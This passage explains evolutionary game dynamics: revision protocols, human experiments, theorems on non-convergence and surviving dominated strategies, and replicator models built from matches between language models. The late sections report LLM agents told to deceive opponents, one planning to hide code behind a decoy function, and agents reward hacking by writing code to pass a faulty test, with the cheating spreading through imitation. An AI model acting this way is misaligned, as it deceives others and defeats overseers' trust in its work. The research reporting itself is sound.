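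The second part, on strict equilibria, holds under any protocol that always moves the population toward a better reply to its current state. All five protocols except logit choice do this. Under best response, a population can leave an equilibrium that is not strict. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, for example, a population with exactly 3/4 stag hunters may stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction, because both strategies are best replies.

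Under logit choice no part holds exactly. The rest point with 12% cooperators is stable and attracts every population, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Full defection is the Nash equilibrium, and it is not a rest point. The rest points approach Nash equilibria as the noise shrinks to zero, but at a fixed noise level a strict equilibrium can have no stable rest point near it. In the same stag hunt, there is a stable state with about 99% stag hunters at a noise level of 0.2, but this state disappears above about 0.28. At 0.5, even a population that starts out hunting stag ends up hunting hare more than 99% of the time, because the mistakes of a few make hunting stag less attractive to the rest.

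The class also affects whether populations settle down. In ordinary Rock–Scissors–Paper, imitators circle the even mixture forever, but agents who use any of the other four protocols converge to it from every starting point. If an ESS uses every strategy, best response and comparison with the average lead all populations to it. The replicator equation also does so for populations that contain every strategy.

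### Which protocols people use

In Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 400 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each group was arranged on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose edges joined up, so every player had four neighbours. In each encounter, defecting earned a player €0.10 more than cooperating would have, and players could compare their payoffs with their neighbours'. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds.

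At first, 62% of the choices in these groups matched the rule of imitating the most successful neighbour, or keeping one's own strategy if one had done best. The unexplained 38% shrank by about 4% of its size each round. With only two options, random choices would match any rule half the time. When Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this, their model attributed 24% of the first choices to imitation and 76% to random choice. For the last round, their formula gives an imitation share of nearly 70%.

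Players also switched when none of their neighbours used the other strategy. Among cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated, 28% defected in the next round, though there were only 45 such cases. Among defectors surrounded by defectors, 25% switched to cooperation, in 1,400 cases. Models of imitation usually assume that such spontaneous changes are rare. When neighbours used different strategies, players were more likely to switch the better the other strategy had done, but they did not follow payoffs strictly. According to the fitted curve, they would adopt the strategy of a neighbour who had earned €1 more about 77% of the time.

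Imitation and best response are hard to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma, because the most successful neighbour is usually a defector and defection is also the best response. An imitator and a calculating player therefore mostly do the same thing. To separate the two, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, let one group of participants compare payoffs and gave another no information about what others earned. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between the groups. But they found that players facing a more successful partner did imitate, and that their switching was related to the size of the payoff gap. This supports proportional imitation as one part of behaviour, though apparently too weak a part to change the overall level of cooperation.

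Players may also learn from their own payoffs alone, whereas the five protocols above all require some information about other players or other strategies. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares simulations of several update rules with experimental results. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all of the results.

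The strongest evidence that people play best responses comes from a coordination game. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had 240 subjects play for 200 rounds in 12 sessions of 20. Everyone gained by making the same choice as others, but one group preferred to coordinate on option a and the other on option b. Subjects knew the payoff tables and saw how many people had chosen each option in the previous round. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round's choices. This figure probably overstates how much people calculated, because once a group has settled on one option, repeating one's last choice is also a best response.

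The remaining choices, about 7.6%, did not look like logit mistakes. Under logit choice, a subject should deviate less often when the best response pays more and more often when the alternative pays more. None of the 12 sessions showed both effects. When a was the best response for everyone, the group that preferred a deviated in 1% to 7% of cases, depending on the payoffs, and the group that preferred b in 18% to 35%. Subjects who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for those who had not. In exit surveys, some of them said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome. Logit choice is a poor model of such deliberate deviations, though it has the right shape for careless errors. The deviations moved every session from one equilibrium to another several times.

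Experiments with whole populations test the mean dynamic more directly than studies of individual choices do. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight people adjusted their strategies continuously while a coloured map showed what each choice would earn at that moment. When strategies could change only slowly, the population mix moved in clear cycles. The direction, size and frequency of these cycles were consistent with standard learning models.

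The protocol may change with experience. Friedman, Huck and colleagues studied a market game in which imitating the most successful competitor makes competition so fierce that everyone does badly. Their subjects imitated at first but gradually stopped. They never seemed to learn the best response either, and in the long run they settled on rules of thumb that rewarded cooperation and allowed for punishment and forgiveness. A model of such people would need switch rates that depend on past experience as well as on current payoffs and shares.

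## Where switching populations fail to reach equilibrium (1996–2022)

If a population whose agents compare payoffs in pairs settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Economists hoped that simple agents would reach one from most starting points in any game, so that equilibrium would not depend on how well anyone reasons. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1998) concluded that agents do reach equilibrium in a range of settings, as a community "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior". Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels had already shown, in an unpublished 1996 paper, that this range cannot include every game.

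### Best responses that go round in circles

In Rock–Scissors–Paper with payoffs of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only equilibrium has a third of the population playing each strategy, and everyone earns −1/3 on average. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals away from this equilibrium toward the edge of the strategy space. Agents who choose best responses don't reach equilibrium either, but their cycle has a fixed size.

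When Paper is the best reply, the population moves straight toward all Paper. Paper earns 0 against itself, so its payoff approaches 0, with the gap shrinking by a factor of e per unit of time. The same happens when Scissors or Rock is the best reply, so the best reply's payoff always approaches 0. This payoff starts at 1 in a population of Rocks. In a population close to the equilibrium of equal thirds, it starts near −1/3, so that population has to move away from the equilibrium as this payoff rises toward 0.

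The states in which the best reply earns exactly 0 form a triangle around the equilibrium. Mathematicians call it the Shapley triangle, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 gave the first example of a learning process that does not converge. At each corner two strategies tie at 0, which is enough to calculate the shares:

| Agents switch their target | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| from Rock to Paper | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
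| from Paper to Scissors | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| from Scissors to Rock | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The population circles the triangle forever, taking about 0.69 units of time on each side. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that under the replicator equation, the running averages of the shares keep moving around the same triangle.

If the gain from a win, w, exceeds the loss from a defeat, l, the argument gives the opposite result. The three payoffs always average (w − l)/3, so the best payoff can never be lower than that. This lower limit is now positive, and the best payoff equals it only when a third of the population plays each strategy. Because the best payoff falls toward 0, it reaches the limit in finite time, and the population stops at equal thirds.

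### Cycles in the laboratory

In the symmetric game, the shares on the triangle average one third each, so long-run averages cannot show whether a population is cycling or at rest. Cason and colleagues therefore used games in which the size of a win or loss depends on which strategies meet. In their unstable game, a draw earns 60 points, a win earns 12 more than a draw (6 more when Rock beats Scissors), and a loss earns 60 fewer (30 fewer when Scissors beats Paper). Their stable game has large wins and small losses. Both games have the same single equilibrium, but best responses lead to a Shapley triangle only in the unstable game.

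Groups of eight played each game in three-minute periods, over 11 sessions. In some periods a player's mix of strategies moved slowly toward the point the player had clicked on, and in others it jumped there immediately.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Average over the Shapley triangle | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
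| Unstable game, slow | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Stable game, slow | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Stable game, instant | 23% | 27% | 50% | 47.6 |

In the unstable game, a typical slow period contained about ten clear cycles. When Cason and colleagues reversed the order in which the strategies beat one another, the cycles ran the other way. Players earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff, as the triangle predicts, and their average choices deviated from the equilibrium toward the triangle. The cycles were smaller than the triangle, which fits agents who choose best responses with some error. Their size is also evidence against the replicator equation, under which the cycles should have grown to the edge.

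In the stable game, the cycles became smaller but unexpectedly did not die out, and even in later periods the population stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. This may be because people adjust in steps that are too large and overshoot.

Some groups could change their choices only every nine seconds, all at once. Cason and colleagues found no consistent direction of rotation in the groups that played the stable game under this rule, and earlier experiments of this kind had reported no cycles. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mistakes in Cason and colleagues' cycle counts and finds significant cycles in these groups too. A more serious limitation is that players saw a coloured map of current payoffs, so the experiment is good evidence about people who can see their best response but weaker evidence about people who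 have to work it out.

### A game that defeats every adjustment rule

Perhaps best-response agents are just using the wrong rule. Some other dynamics do converge to equal thirds even when losses outweigh wins. Hofbauer and Swinkels found a game in which changing the rule does not help:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 0 | 0 | −1 | ε |
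| Strategy 2 earns | ε | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Strategy 3 earns | −1 | ε | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 4 earns | 0 | −1 | ε | 0 |

When ε = 0, strategies 1 and 3 lower each other's payoffs, and so do 2 and 4. A population that contains only two neighbouring strategies, such as 1 and 2 or 4 and 1, avoids these losses, so everyone earns 0 and no other strategy would earn more. These populations form a ring of equilibria. Because both players in every encounter earn the same payoff, any rule that moves the population toward better replies also raises the average payoff, and most populations end up on the ring.

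When ε is slightly above zero, strategy 2 gains a little against 1, 3 against 2, 4 against 3 and 1 against 4. The ring no longer contains any equilibrium, and the only one left is the even mixture of all four strategies. But a small change in payoffs changes a continuous rule only slightly, so most populations still go near the ring and stay there, far from the equilibrium. They earn about 0 there, which is more than the even mixture's payoff of about −1/4.

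Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general result that if a rule always moves the population toward a better reply and depends continuously on the game, then in some games a whole region of starting points never leads to equilibrium.

### Uncoupled rules

The result does not rule out less obvious rules, under which players sometimes move toward worse replies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, dropped the requirement that players try to do better and restricted only what they know. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy and that player's own payoff function, but not on the others' payoff functions. All the protocols in the previous section are uncoupled when each role has its own population.

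Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule guarantees convergence, even for games with a single equilibrium. They require the equilibrium to attract nearby states at an exponential rate. One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan that has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. A player who succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and in the only equilibrium everyone randomises evenly.

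Suppose that player 1 chooses the first action 52% of the time while the others randomise evenly. This is not an equilibrium of Jordan's game. It would be one if player 3 earned 1.083 instead of 1 for choosing the first action when player 1 chooses the second, because player 3 would then be indifferent between the two actions. A rule that always converges must leave all players, including player 1, at rest at the equilibrium of that altered game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and under an uncoupled rule player 1's adjustments cannot depend on player 3's payoffs. So player 1 stays at 52% in Jordan's game as well.

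Likewise, no player corrects a small deviation of their own when the others are at equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the volume of a small set of starting states shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the three players' self-corrections, which is zero. The set therefore keeps its volume and cannot collapse to a point, just as in the two-population replicator equation.

Players' limited information is therefore enough to cause the failure, however simple or sophisticated their rule. If they knew everyone's payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move directly to it.

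There are several ways around the theorem. Uncoupled rules can converge in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. They can also lead to correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. This random search is quite different from a population drifting toward strategies with higher payoffs.

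Even full knowledge of the payoffs does not always lead players to equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers any continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state, applied to a two-player variant of Rock–Scissors–Paper whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. The space of all strategy pairs has no hole, so an attractor that draws in the whole space cannot have one either. The loop does have a hole, so some starting points must lead elsewhere. According to *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (2026), this proved a 2019 conjecture prompted by seven decades of failed attempts to find a convergent rule.

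The example depends on a loop of equilibria, which is a rare coincidence. Milionis and colleagues construct rules that work for all games without such coincidences, but the construction takes exponential time unless equilibria can be computed efficiently. They also show that the problem remains for approximate equilibria. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, there are games in which no rule converges even to the states where nobody could gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies, and these games are not rare.

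### Which rules eliminate dominated strategies

If adaptive agents cannot always find an equilibrium, they might at least stop using strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or mixture of strategies, earns more in every population state.

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates any strategy that another pure strategy dominates, if all strategies are present at the start. As with cooperators and defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio of the worse strategy to the better one keeps shrinking, because the payoff difference never falls below some positive amount. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang extended this in 1992 to all imitative dynamics in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. Dominated strategies also disappear under the best-response rule, because agents never switch to them.

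A strategy dominated only by a mixture of others is harder to eliminate. Suppose that conditions alternate, so that strategy A earns 1 while B earns 9, then A earns 9 while B earns 1, and C always earns 4.5. An even mixture of A and B always earns 5, so it dominates C. Under the replicator equation, C dies out. But if growth rates equal the square roots of payoffs, A and B grow at an average rate of 2 and C at 2.12, so C takes over. Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1996 that ruling out such cases in every game requires growth to be a convex function of payoff, meaning that its slope never falls as payoff rises. They also found a four-strategy game in which the population's own cycles create the changing conditions.

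*Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) explains why separate generations cause the same problem even when offspring numbers equal payoffs. Over two generations, A multiplies by 1 × 9 = 9 and C by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Success therefore depends on the logarithm of the payoff, which rises more slowly as the payoff increases.

### The feeble twin

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that even a strategy dominated by another pure strategy can survive forever under dynamics that meet four conditions. Three are among Sandholm's requirements in the previous section: continuity, rest only at Nash equilibria, and a tendency for strategies with higher payoffs to grow faster. The fourth, innovation, requires that some agents start using an unused strategy if it is the best reply and the population is not at an equilibrium. Pairwise comparison and comparison with the average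 meet all four conditions, but pure imitation and best response do not.

A population that converges under these conditions reaches an equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only if the population never converges. For pairwise comparison and comparison with the average, constructing an example of such survival takes three steps.

The construction begins with a version of Rock–Scissors–Paper in which losses outweigh wins, so the population cycles. It then adds a twin of Scissors, a fourth strategy with exactly the same payoffs. Agents who pick candidate strategies from a list consider Scissors and its twin equally often and abandon them at the same rate, so the two shares become equal. Together they make up more than a third of the population during part of every cycle, so the twin's share repeatedly exceeds 1/6.

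Finally, Hofbauer and Sandholm subtract a small amount d from each of the twin's payoffs, so Scissors strictly dominates this "feeble twin". But the dynamic changes only slightly, so the cycle persists and the twin's share repeatedly rises above 1/6.

The figure of 1/6 depends on agents treating all strategies alike. Without this symmetry, the general theorem guarantees only that the twin's share stays above some positive level. The theorem also requires a more artificial game than Rock–Scissors–Paper, one in which the population cycles under every dynamic that meets the four conditions.

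The proof works for a small enough handicap but gives no threshold. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore calculated the cycles numerically for a win of 1 and a loss of 2. The table shows the largest handicap d at which the twin keeps returning to a given share.

| Twin's share keeps returning to at least | Comparison with the average | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
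| 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

A handicap of 0.66 is two thirds of the payoff from a win. The twin does better under pairwise comparison because an agent who is losing badly with Rock or Paper will switch to the twin for a better payoff, even if that payoff is below average.

Under logit choice, every strategy keeps some users by mistake, but the twin can hold a far larger share than mistakes alone would give it. With very little noise and a tiny handicap, its share repeatedly comes close to 2/7, half of the 4/7 that Scissors reaches at a corner of the Shapley triangle.

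Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people will stop using a strategy once they notice it is dominated, but they doubt that people always notice. In a large game, agents may not know what every strategy would earn in every state, and they are most likely to rely on rules of thumb. The result therefore matters more for a game with hundreds of options than for one with four strategies on a screen, where it matters little.

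### Imitators who favour the rare or the common

The theorem does not seem to cover pure imitation. If Scissors and its twin have equal payoffs, their ratio never changes, as with the brown and grey Doves, and if the twin's payoff is any lower, the twin dies out. But Hofbauer and Sandholm found that the twin survives in a similar game if agents give imitation a weight of 90% and pairwise comparison a weight of only 10%.

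Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, show that dominated strategies can survive even when agents only imitate and never innovate. Suppose an agent who meets someone with the same strategy tries once more. On either try, the agent copies a person with a different strategy with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Users of a common strategy often meet each other, so they get more second tries and switch more often, which favours rare strategies.

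Suppose one strategy always earns 1 and the other always earns u < 1. If x is the share of the population using the worse strategy, the flow into it is proportional to u·(2 − x) and the flow out of it to 1 + x. The two flows balance at x = 1/3 when u = 0.8, and at x = 1/5 when u = 2/3. The worse strategy dies out only if u is 1/2 or less. This example doesn't depend on cycles, but its agents sometimes copy others who earn less than they do.

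If agents copy only those who earn more, a dominated strategy can again survive only in a population that keeps cycling. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that it can survive in such a population, and at shares higher than 1/6. When imitation favours rare strategies, for example because agents list the strategies they have seen and pick one from the list, the share of a slightly handicapped twin never falls far below one half in some games. When agents follow the majority of those they meet, the twin can take over almost the whole population if it starts more common than the strategy that dominates it.

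## Replicator models built from matches between language models (2025–2026)

In the experiments of the last two sections, people played the games. Since 2025, several researchers have given similar games to large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then calculated which kinds of agent would spread. Most of them proceed in three steps:

1. *Define the types.* A type is usually a language model together with an instruction, for example to be cooperative or selfish.
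2. *Let the types play.* The models either choose each move or write programs that play for them. The average payoff of type i against type j becomes the entry a_ij of the payoff matrix.
3. *Calculate the shares.* A replicator equation or an imitation process then runs on these payoffs.

These studies measure the payoffs but assume the rule that converts them into numbers of copies. None of them involves real users switching from one assistant to another.

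Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reports enough payoffs to follow the calculation. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, the strategies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash earned these averages per round:

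| | against aggressive | against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive earns | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| Cooperative earns | 0.985 | 2.574 |

If a share x of the population is cooperative and the rest aggressive, the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.083x − 0.305).

This is a stag hunt. Cooperative agents take over if they start above 28% of the population and die out if they start below.

When the prompt described the game openly, the same model's cooperative strategies earned more against both kinds of opponent, so they would take over from any starting mixture. Against aggressive opponents they led by only 1.239 to 1.232, and sampling error could reverse that lead. A reversal would hardly matter here, because cooperative strategies would still take over from any starting share of at least 1%. In a payoff matrix with narrower margins elsewhere, an error of that size could change which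 populations are stable.

Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated small populations in which agents with higher payoffs leave more copies. Of 500 runs that began with 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral agents, 24% ended with only aggressive agents under the open prompt and 65% under the disguised one. Chance alone would give 67%. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with any of the other three models changed the open-prompt result by at most 12 percentage points, so for Gemini 2.5 Flash the wording mattered more than the choice of model.

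### Agents that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let each player submit a program that can read the opponent's source code before it moves. All their agents in these contests used the same model, Kimi K2, with one of three instructions:

- *Payoff maximisers* try to get the highest score and defend it.
- *Cooperative agents* also try to get a high score, but as cooperatively as possible. They must not deceive or harm the opponent, though they may defend themselves against exploitation.
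- *Deceptive agents* may mislead the opponent wherever this pays, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. Players earn one point for collecting any coin, but lose two when their opponent collects a coin of their own colour. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone.

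In paired contests, each agent wrote ten versions of its program, and from the second version on it could first read the opponent's previous one. The deceptive agents tried to mislead their opponents, and one planned to hide a program that simulates the opponent's next move behind a decoy function that looks like a simple greedy rule. But on average deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and every type of agent did best with a cooperative partner.

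Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers take over from every starting mixture of the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations are both stable, so the starting shares determine which type takes over. They suggest that cooperation does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial reasoning.

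All three types are the same model with different instructions, so the calculation shows which instruction would become common if its use grew in proportion to its payoff. It doesn't show that a deployed model would become more deceptive over time.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies another set of programs, running the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting populations to estimate what proportion lead to each stable population. These proportions forecast how often real populations will reach each outcome only if real populations are equally likely to start anywhere.

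### Users who copy one another's assistants

Players can punish each other directly in pairs, but this is harder in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played in groups. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each combination of model and attitude, the model wrote 512 strategies per game, first in words and then as code. The strategies could respond to how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones did.

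There are three games of 20 rounds each:

- *Public goods.* A player can keep 1 point or contribute it. Each contribution becomes 2 points, which the whole group shares equally.
- *Collective risk.* Everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Those who do not contribute keep 1 point either way.
- *Common pool.* Players harvest a shared stock that regrows. Each can take a modest amount or twice as much.

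In every generation, each user plays four games in random groups, then looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β·Δ)).

Here Δ is how much more the other user earned, with payoffs rescaled from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. A user who switches adopts the other user's model and attitude but gets a fresh strategy generated from them, rather than a copy of the other user's program. In each generation, mutation replaces each user's model with probability 0.25% and, separately, the attitude with the same probability.

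In the main experiment β is 1, so success only weakly affects whom users copy. They copy an equally successful user half the time, and the least successful user possible at least 27% of the time. The shares change according to the probability of switching in one direction minus the probability of switching back, which at β = 1 is always within 8% of Δ/2. Apart from chance and mutation, the population therefore nearly follows the replicator equation at half speed.

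The table shows results averaged over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the worst possible group total and 100% is the best.

| Game and group size | Collective users, β = 0.25 | Collective users, β = 1 | Collective users, β = 4 | Welfare, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% | 65% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% | 18% | 24% | 57% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61% | 56% | 12% | 91% |
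| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% | 23% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% | 19% | 6% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users form the majority in every game at every selection strength. At β = 1, Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini alone make up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. A group of 4 sometimes contains only Collective users, who then do very well, while a group of 64 practically never does. But incentives also change with group size. For each point contributed in the public goods game, a player gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss is almost twice as large in the larger group. Some of the collapse would therefore probably occur with any players who respond to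 incentives.

The Selfish and Collective labels can also be a poor guide to welfare. In the common pool game with β = 4 and groups of 4, welfare rises to 94% even though only 12% of users are Collective. Another 87% are Selfish users of Gemini, whose strategies manage the stock well in small groups.

Zúñiga Bolívar's results look more hopeful. When the three attitudes started out equally common, cooperative strategies won most often for ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference. The games are another likely reason, because a strategy like tit-for-tat can punish a lone partner but cannot target one defector among 63 anonymous others.

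### Who or what makes the copies

The β columns show that the exact shares depend heavily on the assumed rule. In the public goods game with groups of 4, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cuts the share of Collective users from 53% to 18%, although the strategies and the game stay the same. The finding that large groups do worse still holds when β changes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a different rule for updating the population. They entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten classic strategies, starting with two copies of each competitor. The models chose every move and played new matches in each of five phases, so the researchers did not have to assume fixed payoffs. Between phases, the researchers multiplied each competitor's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average. They squared the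 ratio to strengthen selection, so a competitor that scored 10% above average was due 21% more copies. Because the researchers rounded to whole agents, a competitor with two copies had to beat the average by about 12% to be due a third.

None of these rules comes from data on how people choose assistants. Willis and colleagues assume that users know how well others' assistants perform, and they leave out brand loyalty and switching costs. They describe their results as indications of risk, not precise predictions. Companies and customers decide how many copies of a model actually run, as the next section discusses.

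### Multiplying the payoffs

Even the measured part of the method has a problem with units. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes how fast the population evolves under the replicator equation but not the path it follows, as long as the strategies stay the same.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether they do. Two agents using the same model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Over 10,000 games in five languages, with personas that told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, the average rate of cooperation varied with the factor as follows:

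| Model | At the least cooperative scale | At the most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

When Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels, they almost never got ranges this wide, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The effect also differed in direction between models. Grok cooperated much more at ordinary scales than at tiny ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties rose.

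So a matrix measured with penalties of 0.02 and 0.06 is not just a smaller version of one measured with 2 and 6. If two Grok agents chose their moves independently at the rates in the table, their average penalty in the original units would be 5.3 at the scale where they cooperate least and 2.5 at the scale where they cooperate most. Rescaling the penalties could therefore change which type has the higher payoff, which would change the path of the replicator equation as well as its speed.

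The instructions that define the types are unreliable too. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales this pattern reversed for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok. The labels were more reliable in Willis and colleagues' study, where Collective strategies cooperated more than Selfish ones for every model and game. A matrix built from instructed types may therefore have misleading labels unless its builder checks how the agents behave at the payoff scale they will face.

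Han and colleagues could not identify the cause, but models may process fractions differently because fractions are less common in training data. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described penalties but mistakenly asked the agent to maximise a reward. This complicates comparisons between languages, but not between scales within a language.

### Copying without a higher payoff

Models of proportional imitation also assume that agents copy only those who earn more. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) applies such a rule to simple programmed agents in a simulation of cooperation norms. Its language models instead adapt by reading about outcomes and voting on a shared norm. Experiments can test whether language models themselves favour behaviour that earns higher payoffs.

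Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually labeled accepted or rejected.

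When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% after agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This fits a payoff-based rule if we treat acceptance as the payoff, because honest programs failed the faulty test and were recorded as rejected.

When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Under proportional imitation, nobody should copy a rejected cheat, because it brings no higher payoff than honest work. In another experiment, Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and cheating fell only from 96% to 68%.

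Some of these agents may not have been copying. When Vaid told single agents that passing code would be accepted, 44% cheated with no example to copy. The comparison is better without that statement or the labels. Under those conditions, 6% of agents cheated when the record was empty, and 64% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Payoff may also have played a part, since the agents could run the tests and see that the cheat worked. Vaid considers both the possibility that agents took the record as permission and the possibility that they learned the method from it.

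The number of examples mattered less than a standard imitation rule would suggest. Under proportional imitation, an agent looks at one other agent at a time, so three cheaters are three times as likely to be noticed as one. Vaid's agents, however, could read the whole record. One accepted cheat raised the older model GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only to 94%. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a single copying rule for all language models would be wrong.

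Cheating was also less heritable than a strategy in the replicator equation. On a second problem in the same conversation, the rate of cheating was 70% among agents whose record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Other tasks also give reason to doubt that language models mainly copy high-payoff choices. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents on a network repeatedly guessed locations and could see one another's choices. Language models copied 77% of the time and people 54%, but the models' copying had the weakest association with payoff of any group. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports that three models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token, the unit of text they process, when they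 could observe others. Copying poor options did not cause the drop, so the models may be using the information badly in some other way.

A small change to the mean dynamic shows why this matters. Suppose that cheating earns d less than honest work, and that agents follow proportional imitation but honest agents who meet a cheater also copy the cheat at an extra rate c, whatever it earns. If x is the share of cheaters, then

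dx/dt = x(1 − x)(c − d).

A replicator equation built from payoffs alone contains only d and predicts that cheating will die out. If the equation also includes the extra copying, cheating spreads whenever c is greater than d, so a penalty works only if it outweighs the copying.

Vaid's largest experiment gives a rough idea of the combined effect. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. In a randomly mixing population, that rise would imply a c − d of about 0.4 per round. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds, although the warnings changed nobody's payoff.

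## Copying, fine-tuning and retiring software agents in the equations

The simulations in the last section took their growth rules from biology or from models of imitation. Real software agents become more or less common in other ways. A company can start new copies of a model or shut down existing ones. It can also fine-tune a model, training it further to change its behavior, and then move running agents to the new version.

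### One equation for copying and fine-tuning

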